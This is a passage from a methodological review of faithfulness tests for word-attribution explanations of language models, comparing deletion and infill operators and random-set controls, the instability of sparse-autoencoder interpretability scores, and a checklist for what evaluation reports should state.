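| Model and dataset | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, film-review sentences | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B, film-review sentences | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2 2.6B, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
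| Llama 3.1 8B, IMDB reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |

The verdict changes in 9 of the 28 cases if any change between the four categories counts, though some of these changes are tiny. For the other six languages, switching operators moves the win rate across the 55% line in 9 of the 39 cases where both operators gave a result. Most gaps were small, with a median difference between deletion and infill of 1.7 percentage points on the short English texts, so a few large reversals matter more than the typical case.

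Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both operators, treating agreement as strong evidence and the gap as a measure of uncertainty. On one task, for example, Qwen scored almost the same under both operators (77.3% and 77.5%), while Llama 3.2 scored 86.4% under one and 42.6% under the other. But both operators destroy four-fifths of the text and could share a bias even when they agree. Basu and Chakraborty checked whether agreement is reliable on only a handful of clear cases, including four sentences where the gradient highlighted words such as "a" and did worse than every random set.

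Some explanations also seemed worse than chance when compared with random controls. With deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of 56 English cases, 14 of them for gradients. Nine of the 18 were between 45% and 50% and may be indistinguishable from chance, since the 95% interval for one win rate of 34.2% runs from 28.7% to 39.7%, or 5.5 points either side. Lower rates, such as 29.5% for GPT-2's gradient on sentence pairs, are much harder to attribute to chance.

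Basu and Chakraborty also compared ICE with plain comprehensiveness on steps of written reasoning. Llama 70B had a high comprehensiveness score of 0.95 on a set of commonsense questions, but its win rate was 19%, so removing random steps usually did as much damage. Across all 120 tests, the two approaches gave different verdicts on comprehensiveness 44% of the time. That percentage depends on a pass mark of 0.5 for comprehensiveness, which they chose themselves.

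ICE takes about 50 times as much computation as a single measurement. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, it took about 15 minutes per model and dataset on one consumer graphics card.

### Variation from the evaluation pipeline

The removal operator is one of many choices that can change a score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such choices matter together in automated interpretability scores. These scores evaluate descriptions of the internal features that sparse autoencoders find. One language model is given texts that activate a feature and describes the feature, and another tries to predict from the description where it will be active. Researchers use the scores to compare autoencoder designs.

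Van der Ben and colleagues compared three designs, then kept the design fixed and changed the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model writing the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions. They tested two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features per experiment. They measured stability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that every feature kept its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. The results below, with Pythia first, are for two scoring methods, simulation, which predicts the feature's activity word by word, and detection, which picks out the texts that activate it.

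| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |
| Model writing the descriptions | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| Wording of the descriptions | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |

For every scoring method on both models, the four pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's design did. Comparing the sum of four sources with a single one favours that conclusion, but for simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%.

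Average scores did not show how unstable the feature rankings were. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, but the ten features that scored highest on one random draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance. Someone who picked a feature to study because of its high score might have picked a different one after another draw.

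Some of the variation may be real, since a feature that responds to computer code will look different on Wikipedia. The experiments also used only one scoring model and one layer of each language model, and the percentages don't apply to word scores for a classifier. Repeating the evaluation with a fresh random draw before interpreting a difference is still a suitable remedy for those scores. Van der Ben and colleagues advise caution if the stability measure is below 0.5 or if the overlap between top features is less than twice that expected by chance.

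### What the report should contain

A reader can judge an evaluation only if the report includes the choices that could have changed its result. Here is an invented report on a film-review classifier:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | A word is important if removing it lowers the probability of the predicted class. The metric is comprehensiveness, averaged over the top 10%, 20% and 50% of words. |
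| Model | RoBERTa, trained on complete and masked text, 91% accurate on the 500 test reviews |
| Method | LIME with 1,000 altered copies, using the mask token for missing words |
| Operators | Mask token and deletion |
| Random control | 200 random sets per review and cut-off, matched in size, with an average score of 0.21 |
| Seeds | Five trained models, three runs of LIME on each |
| Result | 0.38 with mask tokens (95% interval 0.33 to 0.43) and 0.41 with deletion (0.35 to 0.47), covering variation between reviews and between trained models |
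| Failures | LIME lost to most random sets on 62 reviews, many containing negation. Four reviews were too long to test. |

The definition needs a formula as well as a name. *ERASER* bases comprehensiveness on the model's predicted class, but *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes it as a change in the probability of the correct label. The 2025 paper's formulas are right, but its prose switches the operations that define sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so a reader who had only the prose would calculate the wrong quantities.

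Accuracy shows whether the model could do the task being explained, so a reader needs it to know what kind of model the result describes. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's experiments, GPT-2 got 31% of the sentence-pair questions right, which is no better than guessing among three answers, yet attention's win rate reached 95.5%. With one prompt for IMDB, accuracy was 2% on a task with two answers, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the scoring. A faithful explanation of a bad model can help a developer repair it, so the *User guidelines* for Quantus, a library of evaluation metrics, go too far in warning that a badly behaved model will have useless explanations.

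The report should also give the exact prompt. On film-review sentences, rewording GPT-2's prompt moved attention's win rate from 43.4% to 72.7%, while most changes of operator moved it less.

Each method's configuration belongs in the report because the name of a method doesn't determine its scores, as the gradient results on planted shortcuts showed. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist that asks researchers to state five kinds of choice where they apply:

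- what it means for a word to be absent
- the reference input
- the path from the reference to the real input
- how the method samples altered inputs
- the rule for passing credit back through the network

Under the guidelines, a method's sensitivity to its reference input is a fault only if the researcher hides the choice of reference or presents the result as the only correct one. When two methods disagree, the guidelines recommend first checking that both explain the same output, use the same units of text and represent missing units in the same way, then that each has run long enough to be accurate. If any of these differ, the disagreement may not indicate which method is better.

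The result also depends on how the metric is implemented in software. Quantus's developers warn that the metrics' inventors haven't verified its code, and that missing formulas and settings left room for interpretation. They list three settings that often change results: how the metric alters the input, how it rescales the scores, and whether it uses the scores' signs.

An unsuitable operator can make a method look bad. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced words with a token for unknown words, which GPT-2 doesn't handle well, attention's win rate on film-review sentences was 12.9%, compared with 59.8% when they deleted the words. Naming the operator lets readers spot this problem, and testing with a second operator shows how much the result depends on the choice of operator.

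Comparing an explanation's score with the scores of random sets of words shows whether it is high or low. Each random set must contain as many words as the explanation, because removing more words usually harms the prediction more. The number of random sets limits how small the p-value can be.

Researchers need several seeds because both the attribution method and the training may involve chance, and they should report which of them varied. Quantus points out that retraining can make a model switch between two highly correlated features, and a reader who didn't know about the retraining might blame the attribution method for the change.

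An interval reflects only the sources of variation included in its calculation. Basu and Chakraborty report a win rate of 15.8% for attention on GPT-2 in French, with an interval from 11.2% to 20.4%. In another table in the same paper, they report 49.0% for the same model, language, method and share of tokens. Some other setting probably differed between the two experiments. An interval that reflects only the choice of texts doesn't show how much the result could change with such a setting.

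A single metric isn't enough either. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also argues that no one metric is sufficient for every task. Reporting several metrics, including where they disagree, stops a researcher from publishing only the favourable one.

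Finally, the report should list the inputs on which the method failed and those the evaluator left out. Gradients on Llama 3.1 had an average win rate of 46.0% on film-review sentences, which could be mistaken for slight bad luck. The individual failures show the method picking an opening "a" over words such as "gorgeous" and "tender". Exclusions can change what an average describes. When van der Ben and colleagues required ten activating examples for each feature, they lost 51% of the features on Apertus-8B, so the remaining scores described only features active often enough to test.
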